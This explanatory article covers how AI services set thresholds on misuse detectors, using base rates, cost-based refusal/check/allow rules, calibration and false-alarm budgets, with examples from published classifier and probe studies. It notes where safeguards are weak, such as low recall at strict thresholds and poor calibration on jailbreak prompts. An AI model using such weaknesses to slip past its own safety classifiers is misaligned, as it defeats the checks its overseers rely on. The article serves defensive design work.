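# Acting on an AI safety flag: when to refuse a request, check it again or limit the rate

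## What a safety flag is, and why most flags on rare misuse are false alarms

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually run detectors alongside the model to catch misuse, such as requests for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into someone else's computers. A detector is an automated classifier that scores a request, an answer or both for likely misuse, and raises a flag when the score crosses a set value. The service can then refuse the request, check it again, limit how often the account can send requests, or only record the flag.

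Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge that current training methods are not robust enough on their own. Detectors make mistakes too, either flagging a harmless request (a false alarm) or failing to flag a harmful one (a miss). Where misuse is rare, even a very good detector raises far more false alarms than correct flags, which limits what a service can reasonably do about a flag.

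### Where detectors sit

The simplest place for a detector is in front of the model, where it scores the request before the model answers. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, notes that blocking a request here saves the cost of running the main model, and that the check can often run alongside the main request so the user does not wait for it. This detector cannot catch an innocent-looking request that produces a harmful answer. For that, the service needs a detector on the output, which scores the text as the model generates it. The delay from an output check is harder to hide from the user, since the service may have to hold text back until the detector has passed it.

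A detector can also assess the prompt and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such an "exchange classifier", which Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens (the word fragments a model produces one by one), each time together with the prompt. This helps because an answer that looks harmless alone may look different next to the question that produced it. The team paid outsiders to attack this system and an older one with separate input and output detectors. Both were set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, or about half the rate. The exchange classifier's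 rate is uncertain because it rests on only two vulnerabilities. The system also cost about 50% more to run.

A probe is a very small detector that works on the guarded model's internal activations rather than on text. Activations are the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. Since the model computes them anyway, a probe adds almost no computation.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

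Whatever its position, a detector produces a number, and somebody has to choose the value at which the number counts as a flag. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, a probe computes a quantity $f(X)$ from the activations $X$, adds a constant $b$, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$, and raises a flag if

$$\sigma(f(X) + b) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. A service can set several thresholds on the same score, one for each response it has in mind.

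A detector's threshold determines its recall, which is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. The overlap is greatest for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study falsely flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts but 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

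The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the corner where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero, and ends at the opposite corner, where it flags everything and both are 100%. Random guessing would produce a straight diagonal line between them, while a useful detector's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

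Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) report several points on one such curve in *Reasoning's Razor*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model as a safety classifier and tested it on ToxicChat, a set of prompts that real people typed into a public chatbot demo. With the threshold strict enough to hold false alarms to 1% of harmless prompts, the classifier caught 27.3% of the harmful ones. Allowing 3% false alarms raised this recall to 58.0%, and allowing 5% raised it to 74.3%. At its default threshold, the classifier caught 88.4%, the sort of figure that gets quoted, with false alarms at 6.7%. A service that can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand harmless requests needs a much stricter threshold than any of these, at which this classifier's recall would be at most 27.3% and probably well below that.

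A classifier that performs well on average can still perform badly at low false-alarm rates. The same team found that letting classifiers reason in writing before deciding improved their overall accuracy, but cut the trained safety classifier's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 40.0% to 13.8%, averaged over the test sets. The reasoning pushed scores towards the extremes, so wrong verdicts had nearly as much confidence as right ones and no threshold could separate them.

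### From error rates to precision

The important probability after a flag is how likely the flagged request is to be harmful. It depends on how common misuse is among all requests, so neither rate is enough to determine it.

Take an invented service that handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Its detector has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is a much better detector than the one on the ToxicChat curve. An average day, rounded, looks like this:

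| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All requests | 10,090 | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

We can calculate three more measures from the table. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful (100 in 10 million, or 0.001%). The flag rate is the share of all requests that the detector flags, correctly or not (10,090 in 10 million, or about 0.1%). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful (90 in 10,090, or about 0.9%), so roughly one flag in 112 is correct.

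Bayes' rule, the theorem that turns a probability of evidence given a cause into a probability of the cause given the evidence, gives the general formula. Write $H$ for "the request is harmful" and $F$ for "the detector flags it", and let $\pi$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Then

$$P(H \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(F)} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The left side is precision and the denominator is the flag rate, made up of true flags and false ones. Dividing the chance that a flag is right by the chance that it is wrong gives a form that is easier to use in one's head:

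$$\frac{P(H \mid F)}{1 - P(H \mid F)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

The flag multiplies the odds of harm by $r/f$. In the invented service that factor is 0.9/0.001, or 900, so the flag is strong evidence. But the odds before the flag are about 1 in 100,000, so the odds after it are still only about 9 in 1,000.

The formula also shows that reducing false alarms would raise precision much more than improving recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level, with recall unchanged, would raise it to 8.3%. For half of all flags to be correct, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms a day, or about one for every 111,000 harmless requests.

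Overall accuracy doesn't show whether this detector is useful. The detector classifies 99.9% of requests correctly, but one that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.999% of them.

### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

The same problem affects intrusion detection systems, which scan a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that, contrary to earlier belief, the false-alarm rate is the factor that limits their usefulness. A fuller journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's medical example, suppose a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people,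 and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000, twice that of the invented AI service. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same as in the running example, about 2% of its alarms would be real. In the few published tests, he found several systems with false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close to the rate he asked for. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption and called for real measurements.

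He cared about precision because the alarms would go to a lone security officer with other duties. No experiments in computer security had tested how people respond to false alarms, so he drew on studies of control rooms in power stations and factories. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings were false.

An AI service differs in that its software can act on a flag without anyone at the company reading it, so 10,000 false alarms a day need not wear out any staff. The false alarms instead burden the people whose harmless requests the software refuses or delays. If the company does send its flags to human reviewers, the reviewers face the same problem Axelsson described, because they must read some 10,090 cases to find the 90 real ones.

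### Test scores and live traffic

The base rate is also why a detector's published scores are a poor guide to how reliable its flags are in use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark designed to study it. They avoid the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, because it changes with the share of harmful examples in the test set.

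That share can be enormous. In PolyGuard-PL, one of the test sets used in *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, 43.7% of the examples are harmful. In ToxicChat the figure is roughly 7%, according to Artificial Analysis. Compare what a company finds when it measures its own traffic: OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts. These are signs of distress and not misuse, but they give a sense of how rare a serious category can be. Here is what the detector of the running example, unchanged, would achieve on 10 million requests at each of those base rates:

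| Base rate | Where a rate like this occurs | True flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | The invented service | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | ChatGPT messages, signs of psychosis or mania | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | ChatGPT messages, signs of suicidal thoughts | 4,500 | 9,995 | 31% |
| 7% | ToxicChat | 630,000 | 9,300 | 98.5% |
| 43.7% | PolyGuard-PL | 3,933,000 | 5,630 | 99.9% |

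The detector and its ROC curve are the same in every row. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports precision state the assumed base rate, and give a range when the true rate is uncertain, as it usually is. It adds that a service can raise the effective base rate by checking only at high-value decision points. The base rate also depends on whether messages or users are counted. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages but explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of weekly users, so a detector that judges whole accounts may face a higher base rate than one that judges single messages.

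Measurements on real traffic support the arithmetic. *Baszta* cites an earlier evaluation of three classifiers on user traffic, a few percent of which was harmful. Their precision was 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7%. Misuse in the invented service is more than a thousand times rarer than harmful input was in that traffic.

Even a detector with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents a detector that wrongly flags 1.1% to 1.4% of harmless prompts, averaged over seven test sets, depending on the model it guards. In the invented service, a 1.1% rate would mean 110,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 0.1% of its flags would be correct even if the detector missed nothing.

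The system that Anthropic now describes as production-grade does far better. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on a month of live Claude traffic, without letting it act, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries. Their paper defines it over all queries, but the difference is slight when misuse is this rare. At that rate, the hypothetical service would see 5,000 flags a day. Only 100 of the day's requests are harmful, so at most 2% of the flags could be correct.

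### The possible responses

So a service has to decide what to do with flags that it knows to be mostly wrong. The options, from mildest to most severe:

- It can allow the request and record the flag, so that a pattern may show up later.
- It can impose a rate limit, a cap on how many requests the account may make in a given time.
- It can check again with a verifier, a slower and more accurate detector that sees only what the first one passes on (an arrangement known as a cascade).
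- It can fall back, which means answering with a less capable model.
- It can refuse to answer.
- It can suspend the account.

Services already use some of these for purposes other than preventing misuse. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model, chosen because it handles such conversations better, not because it can do less.

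The responses differ greatly in how they affect innocent users. Suspending every flagged account in the invented service could lock out close to 10,000 innocent customers a day to stop 90 harmful requests. Only recording the flags would do almost no harm to customers, but it would stop none of those requests. Precision measures how often the service would act against the right person, so the service also has to weigh the harm each mistake would do before it sets a threshold.

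## Putting a price on each error and deriving the thresholds

The most direct way to weigh the two mistakes is to put a number on the harm each one does. Let $F$ be the harm done by refusing a harmless request (a false alarm), and $L$ the harm done by answering a harmful one (a miss). The two don't have to be measured in money, but they do have to share a unit. The most convenient unit is one false alarm, so that $F = 1$ and $L$ is the number of harmless requests the service would be willing to refuse in order to stop one harmful request.

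### Refusing or allowing

Suppose for now that the service can only refuse a request or allow it. Let $p$ be the probability that the request is harmful, given its score. Refusing is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)F$. Allowing is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is $pL$. Refusing is cheaper when

$$(1-p)F < pL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

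Elkan (2001) derived this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any choice between two actions when there are two possible truths. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

Assume that a miss in the invented service is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A flagged request has a 0.9% chance of being harmful, which is well above the threshold. If refusing and allowing were the only options, the service should therefore refuse every flagged request, even though almost all the flags are wrong. Counting each false alarm as one unit of loss, refusing them all would lose 10,000 units a day through false alarms, while allowing them all would lose 90,000 through harm.

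Elkan similarly argues that it can be rational for a bank to decline a large card payment that is probably genuine. In his example, declining a genuine payment costs the bank \$20 in customer annoyance, and declining a fraudulent one gains it \$20. Approving a genuine payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore decline a \$100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, but a \$10,000 payment if it is above 2.1%. An AI service can likewise set a lower threshold for biological weapons than for spam, because $L$ is much larger.

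The bank example also shows that $F$ and $L$ are differences. $F$ is how much worse off everyone is when the service refuses a harmless request than when it answers that request. Elkan warns that people easily measure costs from different starting points. A service that counted a lost sale as a cost of refusing, and again as a missing benefit of answering, would double $F$.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same threshold in computer security to decide which alerts a company's security staff should look at. It adds a sensible safety rule, which is to escalate a very uncertain alert even if its probability is slightly below the threshold, but it doesn't specify how far below. Treating the closer look as a third action with its own cost sets that limit.

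### Adding a check as a third action

The idea of accepting a cost to avoid a doubtful decision goes back to early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) looked for the recognition system with the lowest expected cost, given the cost of each consequence of its decisions. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the best rule for when such a system should "reject" a character, meaning decline to classify it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) restates the rule to say that the system should reject whenever the expected cost of its best guess is higher than the cost of rejecting.

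Abstaining has a fixed cost in Chow's rule. An AI service that passes a doubtful request to a verifier pays for the check and also bears the verifier's mistakes. Let $c$ be the cost of one check, including any delay to the user. Let $m$ be the share of harmful requests that the verifier lets through, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it stops. (In this section $f$ belongs to the verifier, not to the detector.) The three responses then cost:

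| Response | If the request is harmful | If it is harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $L$ | 0 | $pL$ |
| Refuse | 0 | $F$ | $(1-p)F$ |
| Check | $c + mL$ | $c + fF$ | $c + pmL + (1-p)fF$ |

Checking beats allowing when $c + pmL + (1-p)fF < pL$. Collecting the terms in $p$ on one side gives

$$p > \frac{c + fF}{(1-m)L + fF}$$

The numerator is the loss from checking a harmless request, and the first term in the denominator is the harm a check prevents when the request is harmful.

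Checking beats refusing when $c + pmL + (1-p)fF < (1-p)F$, which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{(1-f)F - c}{(1-f)F + mL}$$

The numerator is what the check saves on a harmless request, minus the cost of the check. The $mL$ in the denominator is the harm that the verifier misses.

As an invented example, suppose $F = 1$ and $L = 1{,}000$ still hold, a check is a hundredth as bad as a false alarm ($c = 0.01$), and the verifier misses 5% of harmful requests and stops 2% of harmless ones. The lower threshold is then $0.03/950.02$, or about 0.003%, and the upper one is $0.97/50.98$, or about 1.9%. The service should allow requests whose probability of being harmful is below the lower threshold, check those between the two and refuse those above the upper one.

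The running detector's flags, at 0.9%, fall in the checking band. Here is what an average day costs under each policy, including 10,000 units for the 10 harmful requests that the detector never flags:

| Response to every flag | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Cost of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Refuse | 90 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 85.5 | 200 | 14,800 |

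Checking lets through four or five harmful requests a day that a flat refusal would have stopped, but it spares 9,800 innocent users a refusal. The checks cost only about 100 units.

The 0.9% is an average over all flags, and a flagged request is more likely to be harmful the higher its score. The service should therefore apply the thresholds to each request's own probability, which may mean refusing a few of the highest-scoring requests without a check. Kramár and colleagues built a similar two-stage system for Google's Gemini models. It allows requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model.

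### What moves the thresholds

The verifier's miss rate matters most for the upper threshold. With a perfect verifier at the same price, $m$ and $f$ would both be zero, the formulas would reduce to Chow's rule, and the checking band would run from 0.001% to 99%. The 5% miss rate alone lowers the top of the band to about 2%, because every harmful request sent for checking carries an expected loss of 50. If the verifier missed more than about 11% of harmful requests, refusing the average flagged request would be better than checking it.

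$L$ is the hardest number to choose, so the table shows how much depends on it, with everything else kept as before. In the running example, an unflagged request has about a 0.0001% chance of being harmful.

| Cost of a miss ($L$) | Allow below | Refuse above | Flagged requests | Unflagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% | 16% | check | allow |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 1.9% | check | allow |
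| 10,000 | 0.0003% | 0.19% | refuse | allow |
| 100,000 | 0.00003% | 0.02% | refuse | check |

Checking has the lowest expected loss of any response to an average flag when $L$ is between about 4 and 2,150, so the service can be wrong about $L$ by a large factor and still make the right choice. But at an $L$ of 100,000, it should refuse every flagged request and send the rest of its traffic to the verifier.

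The price of the check can also rule it out. At the two-action threshold, where refusing and allowing cost the same, a check has the most to offer. If it doesn't pay there, it doesn't pay anywhere. Putting $p = F/(F+L)$ into the expected costs shows that checking is worthwhile at some probability only if

$$c < (1 - m - f)\,\frac{FL}{F+L}$$

In the running example the limit is 0.93, so the check could cost almost as much as a wrongful refusal before it became useless.

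Doctors have used this reasoning since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer brought thresholds into clinical decisions. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) worked out when a clinic in rural Burkina Faso should treat a feverish patient for malaria, test first or do neither. Among older children and adults in the rainy season, malaria caused 25.1% of fevers. When the team counted only deaths, testing was the best choice at any probability between 3% and 60.9%, so the clinic should test these patients. When the team added the cost of the test and the drugs, the most a test could cost and still be worth using was €0.64. The actual test cost €0.71, so it was not worth using at any probability. Even a low-cost check may not be worth running if the mistake it prevents also costs little. For an AI service, the size of $F$ depends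 on whether a person or a pipeline is waiting for the answer.

### Turning scores into probabilities

All of these formulas use $p$, but a detector produces a score. The score can stand in for $p$ only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 20% of the requests scored 0.2 and 90% of those scored 0.9 are harmful. Otherwise the service will set its thresholds in the wrong places. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

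Even a detector that is perfectly calibrated on its test set will be badly wrong on live traffic, because harmful requests are so much rarer there. Elkan gives a correction for this. It is easiest to use with odds. If the score $p$ is correct where the base rate is $b$, the probability $p'$ where the base rate is $b'$ follows from

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

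If a detector is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful and then used in the invented service, where the base rate is 0.001%, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of only 0.1% that the request is harmful. The lower threshold of 0.003% becomes a score of about 0.76, and the upper threshold of 1.9% becomes a score of about 0.9995. The service should check a request that scores 0.999 and refuse one that scores 0.9997, so it would have to tell those two scores apart.

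Many detectors can't do that, especially classifiers that reason before deciding. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one reasoning classifier's scores were at zero or one, while a version that output only a label had much smoother scores.

Elkan's correction also assumes that only the base rate differs between the test set and live traffic, with harmful and harmless requests each looking the same in both. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the detector or when harmless live requests are more ambiguous than those in the test set.

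Detectors are often poorly calibrated even before the base rate changes. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured it for nine safety classifiers on 12 data sets. Every classifier's average error was above 10%, mostly because of overconfidence. Attacks made calibration worse. WildGuard, one of the best of the nine, still classified prompts well on a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), but its calibration error there was 34.9%.

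The same problem occurs when newer models are used on different data sets. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) reports tests of models built to return a probability instead of text. One of them, Jev, which its developer presents as well calibrated, had an error of 3.4% on one set of moderation prompts and 18.3% on another. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna had an error of 10.3% on the first set and 29.7% on the second.

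Simple methods can make a model's confidence scores more accurate. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single constant, chosen on labelled examples, to make it more or less confident overall. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, this cut the label-only classifier's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. For classifying prompts, Liu and colleagues got better results with contextual calibration, which corrects a model's bias towards one label and needs no labelled examples.

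A low calibration error is weak evidence that the thresholds are right, because it is an average over a whole test set, while these decisions depend on a narrow range of scores near the top of the scale. A detector could have an average error of 1.5% and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the requests it scores above 0.99. The service has to check calibration on requests that score close to its own thresholds. This takes a lot of labelled traffic, because only about one request in 32,000 is harmful at the lower threshold.

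### Weighting error rates

A service can avoid probabilities by measuring the detector's error rates on labelled data and choosing the threshold that gives the lowest weighted sum of those rates. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for their probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

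These weights apply to error rates, and the two rates are shares of groups of very different sizes. In the invented service, one percentage point of false alarms is 100,000 harmless requests a day, while one percentage point of misses is one harmful request a day. Giving the false alarm rate ten times the weight therefore doesn't mean that annoying a user is ten times as bad as helping an attacker.

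To convert the weights into costs per request, write FPR for the false-alarm rate and FNR for the miss rate, and let $\pi$ be the base rate as before. The expected cost of errors per request is

$$(1-\pi)\,F \times \text{FPR} + \pi\,L \times \text{FNR}$$

Minimising $50 \times \text{FPR} + 5 \times \text{FNR}$ picks the same threshold if the coefficients are in the same proportion, so that

$$\frac{(1-\pi)F}{\pi L} = \frac{50}{5}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{L}{F} = \frac{5}{50} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

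If one request in 100,000 is harmful, $L/F$ is about 10,000, which means the weights make one miss about 10,000 times as bad as one false alarm. This ratio is very sensitive to the base rate, which is an assumption. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same weights would make a miss only about 1,000 times as bad.

Kramár and colleagues justify the weights partly by the rarity of attacks, though they write that "true negatives are very rare", which must be a slip. They add that they want almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic but can accept some on security questions. Converting the weights to a penalty per error complicates that second reason. Suppose security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic. With a weight of 2 on that group and 50 on the rest, each wrongly flagged security question would count about four times as much as each wrongly flagged ordinary prompt. It would count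 less only if security questions made up more than about 4% of harmless traffic.

The team had earlier given misses a weight of 1, which at the same assumed base rate makes a miss about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. False alarms fell, but the team found the miss rates far too high and revised the weights. For the probe design it later selected, the miss rate on short attack prompts was 16.7% with the old weights and 8.6% with the new ones. The revision suggests that the team chose the weights by judging which results were acceptable, not by independently estimating the harm. That is a reasonable way to work, but it means the implied figure of 10,000 is not evidence of how harmful a miss is.

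Weights also show when a detector is too weak to justify refusals. Among the ToxicChat classifier's settings that allow 1%, 3% and 5% false alarms, the 3% setting is best if the false-alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate. The running example, with $L = 1{,}000$ and a base rate of 0.001%, implies a weighting of 100 to 1. At that weighting, all three settings are worse than switching the detector off if the only response to a flag is to refuse. The 1% setting would stop about 27 harmful requests a day, worth 27,000, but its false alarms would cost 100,000.

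### Setting limits when nobody can price a miss

Every method so far needs a value for $L$, and nobody has a good one for the worst kinds of misuse. Estimates of the harm from helping someone build a biological weapon could differ by many orders of magnitude. A very large $L$ also gives absurd answers. If a miss were 10 million times as bad as a false alarm and the service could only refuse or allow, it should refuse every request, flagged or not.

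A threshold can sometimes be elicited from people's judgment instead of being built up from prices. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes doing this with clinicians, who intuitively weigh the harms of treating against those of not treating. The equivalent question for an AI company is how many harmless requests it would be willing to refuse in order to stop one harmful one. People may well be able to answer that for spam or credit card fraud, but their answers about mass casualties are much harder to trust.

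The alternative is to put a limit on one kind of error and then make the other as small as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after the founders of modern hypothesis testing. For a service that wants to limit false alarms, it means choosing a maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and finding the detector and threshold that

$$\text{minimise FNR} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR} \le \alpha$$

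Tong, Feng and Li (2016) point out in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* that, to set a threshold from a false-alarm budget, the scores only have to rank more suspicious requests above less suspicious ones and don't have to be probabilities. The service therefore doesn't have to calibrate the scores, just as it doesn't have to decide how bad each kind of error is. It can also measure its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, which is plentiful and almost entirely harmless.

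A threshold that just meets the false-alarm limit on a sample of harmless examples can have a true false-alarm rate above that limit. When Tong and colleagues set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated data sets with a limit of 5%, the true rate was over the limit about half the time. They instead choose a stricter threshold, using the exact probability that a threshold placed at a given rank among the harmless scores will break the limit. The strictest choice is the highest score among $n$ harmless examples, which leaves a chance of at most $(1-\alpha)^n$ that the true rate exceeds a limit of $\alpha$. For a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the service needs at least 2,995 harmless examples that were not used to train the detector. With more examples, it can use a less strict threshold and catch more misuse.

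The main objection to a false-alarm budget is that it doesn't limit misses. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) warns that the miss rate can be high under this approach. The budget also stays the same when the threat changes. If attacks became ten times as common, each flag would be much more likely to be right, and the cost rule would require more refusals.

Choosing a budget also implies a cost ratio between misses and false alarms. Franc and colleagues proved that, for classifiers that may abstain, minimising cost, limiting errors and limiting abstentions all lead to the same form of rule, with a threshold on expected cost. Something similar holds here, because a cost ratio and a budget each select a point on the same ROC curve. If the invented service refuses every flagged request at its 0.1% false-alarm rate, it turns away 10,000 harmless requests to stop 90 harmful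 ones. That makes sense only if a miss is at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone at the company should calculate this ratio and decide whether they agree with it.

For catastrophic misuse, a service may prefer to limit misses. It can set a recall floor, for example that the detector must catch 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and accept whatever false-alarm rate follows. This suits harms so large that no gain in convenience could outweigh them. But measuring recall requires harmful examples, and the service has few real ones. By the same arithmetic as above, it would need at least 299 harmful examples, all of them caught, to establish 99% recall with 95% confidence. Even then, the result holds only for attacks like those in the sample, so a test on last year's attacks gives little assurance that the detector will catch a new kind.

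There can also be a great many false alarms. At its default threshold, the ToxicChat classifier would flag 670,000 harmless requests a day in the invented service and still fall well short of 99% recall. A company would not refuse that many requests, but it might be willing to check them.

A limit on the share of allowed requests that turn out to be harmful does very little when misuse is rare. Messoudi and Mansar tested limits of this kind from 5% to 50%, on test sets where 44% to 67% of the examples were positive (harmful, in the safety tasks). They found that simple ways of choosing the threshold broke the limit in roughly half of their settings, compared with 7.8% for a method based on statistical testing. In the invented service, only 0.001% of requests would be harmful if all were allowed, so the service would meet any of those limits without a detector. Limits on recall and on the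 false-alarm rate don't have this weakness, because neither depends on the base rate.

An operator might want both a strict limit on false alarms and a high minimum recall, but often no single threshold will meet both. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* leaves some cases undecided, which can reduce both kinds of error among the rest. In an AI service, the undecided requests are the ones to check.

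Anthropic's two-stage system limits missed attacks at the first stage and false alarms at the second. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from the company's own red-teaming (attacks that people carry out to test a system). A flag at this stage leads only to a check, so false alarms do little harm. They set the second classifier, whose flags lead to refusals, so that on its own it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on false alarms but gave them up because a tiny change in a detector could move it from acceptable to unacceptable, which made comparisons confusing. This drawback matters more when comparing dozens of research designs than when a company with one detector is deciding how many customers it is prepared to turn away.

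## What a false alarm costs in a chat and in an automated pipeline

The harm of a false alarm, written as $F$ in the formulas above, depends on whether a person or a program is waiting for the answer. In a chat, a person sees that something has gone wrong and can react. In a pipeline, software calls the model, often hundreds of times in a row, and the damage depends on whether the developer planned for a missing answer. The same detector can therefore do much more harm in a pipeline than in a chat, even at the same threshold.

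### One false alarm in a chat

Suppose a pharmacy student asks a chatbot how a nerve toxin works, and a detector flags the question. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, describes what happens next. By default, a less capable model answers, and the service shows a notice about the switch and labels the answer with that model's name. If the student has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and she can edit the question and try again or send it unchanged to the weaker model. She can also report the mistake, and an organisation that does legitimate security or biology research can apply for looser restrictions.

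The student loses a minute or two and perhaps gets a slightly worse answer. She may also trust the service a little less, which is harder to measure because people who leave after repeated false alarms rarely explain why.

Rewording the question doesn't always help, because text the user never typed can trigger a flag. Anthropic runs its checks on everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and content from connectors (links to the user's other services). If the cause is on page 40 of an attached report, editing the question won't remove it. The flagged text also stays in the conversation, so the detector may flag it again when the user switches back to the stronger model.

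### One false alarm in a pipeline

Now suppose a program summarises 1,000 toxicology papers overnight, with one call per paper, and the detector flags the 300th. The program calls the model through an API (application programming interface), where Anthropic doesn't switch models unless the developer has set this up.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately broad classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when one of these classifiers blocks a request, the API returns status code 200, the web's standard code for success. The only sign of trouble is the word "refusal" in the `stop_reason` field. Heloir Yan's commentary on the launch, *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), points out that retry rules and alerts usually look for error codes, so they miss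 these refusals.

What happens next depends on the developer's code:

- The program may halt because it can't process an empty answer. The developer loses the rest of the night's work but finds out in the morning.
- It may store a blank summary and carry on. The final report then covers fewer papers than its readers think, and the missing papers are probably the most sensitive ones, not a random few.
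- It may send the same request over and over. Bricken and colleagues warn that the classifier will simply block it again, because the flagged text is still there. Under its current rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic also charges for refusals by its biology classifiers, so the loop costs money.
- It may go on with a weaker model, if the developer configured a fallback. The quality of the summaries then varies from paper to paper, and nobody can tell which are which unless the program records the model that wrote each one.

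For *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), a team sent medical benchmark questions to Fable 5 through the API. The team understood from the launch documentation that the older Opus 4.8 would answer whatever Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions, and the API reported no change of model for any of them. On one set of exam questions, 266 of the 305 refusals contained no text. The paper treats this as a departure from Anthropic's description, but it is more likely that the team did not request a fallback in its API calls.

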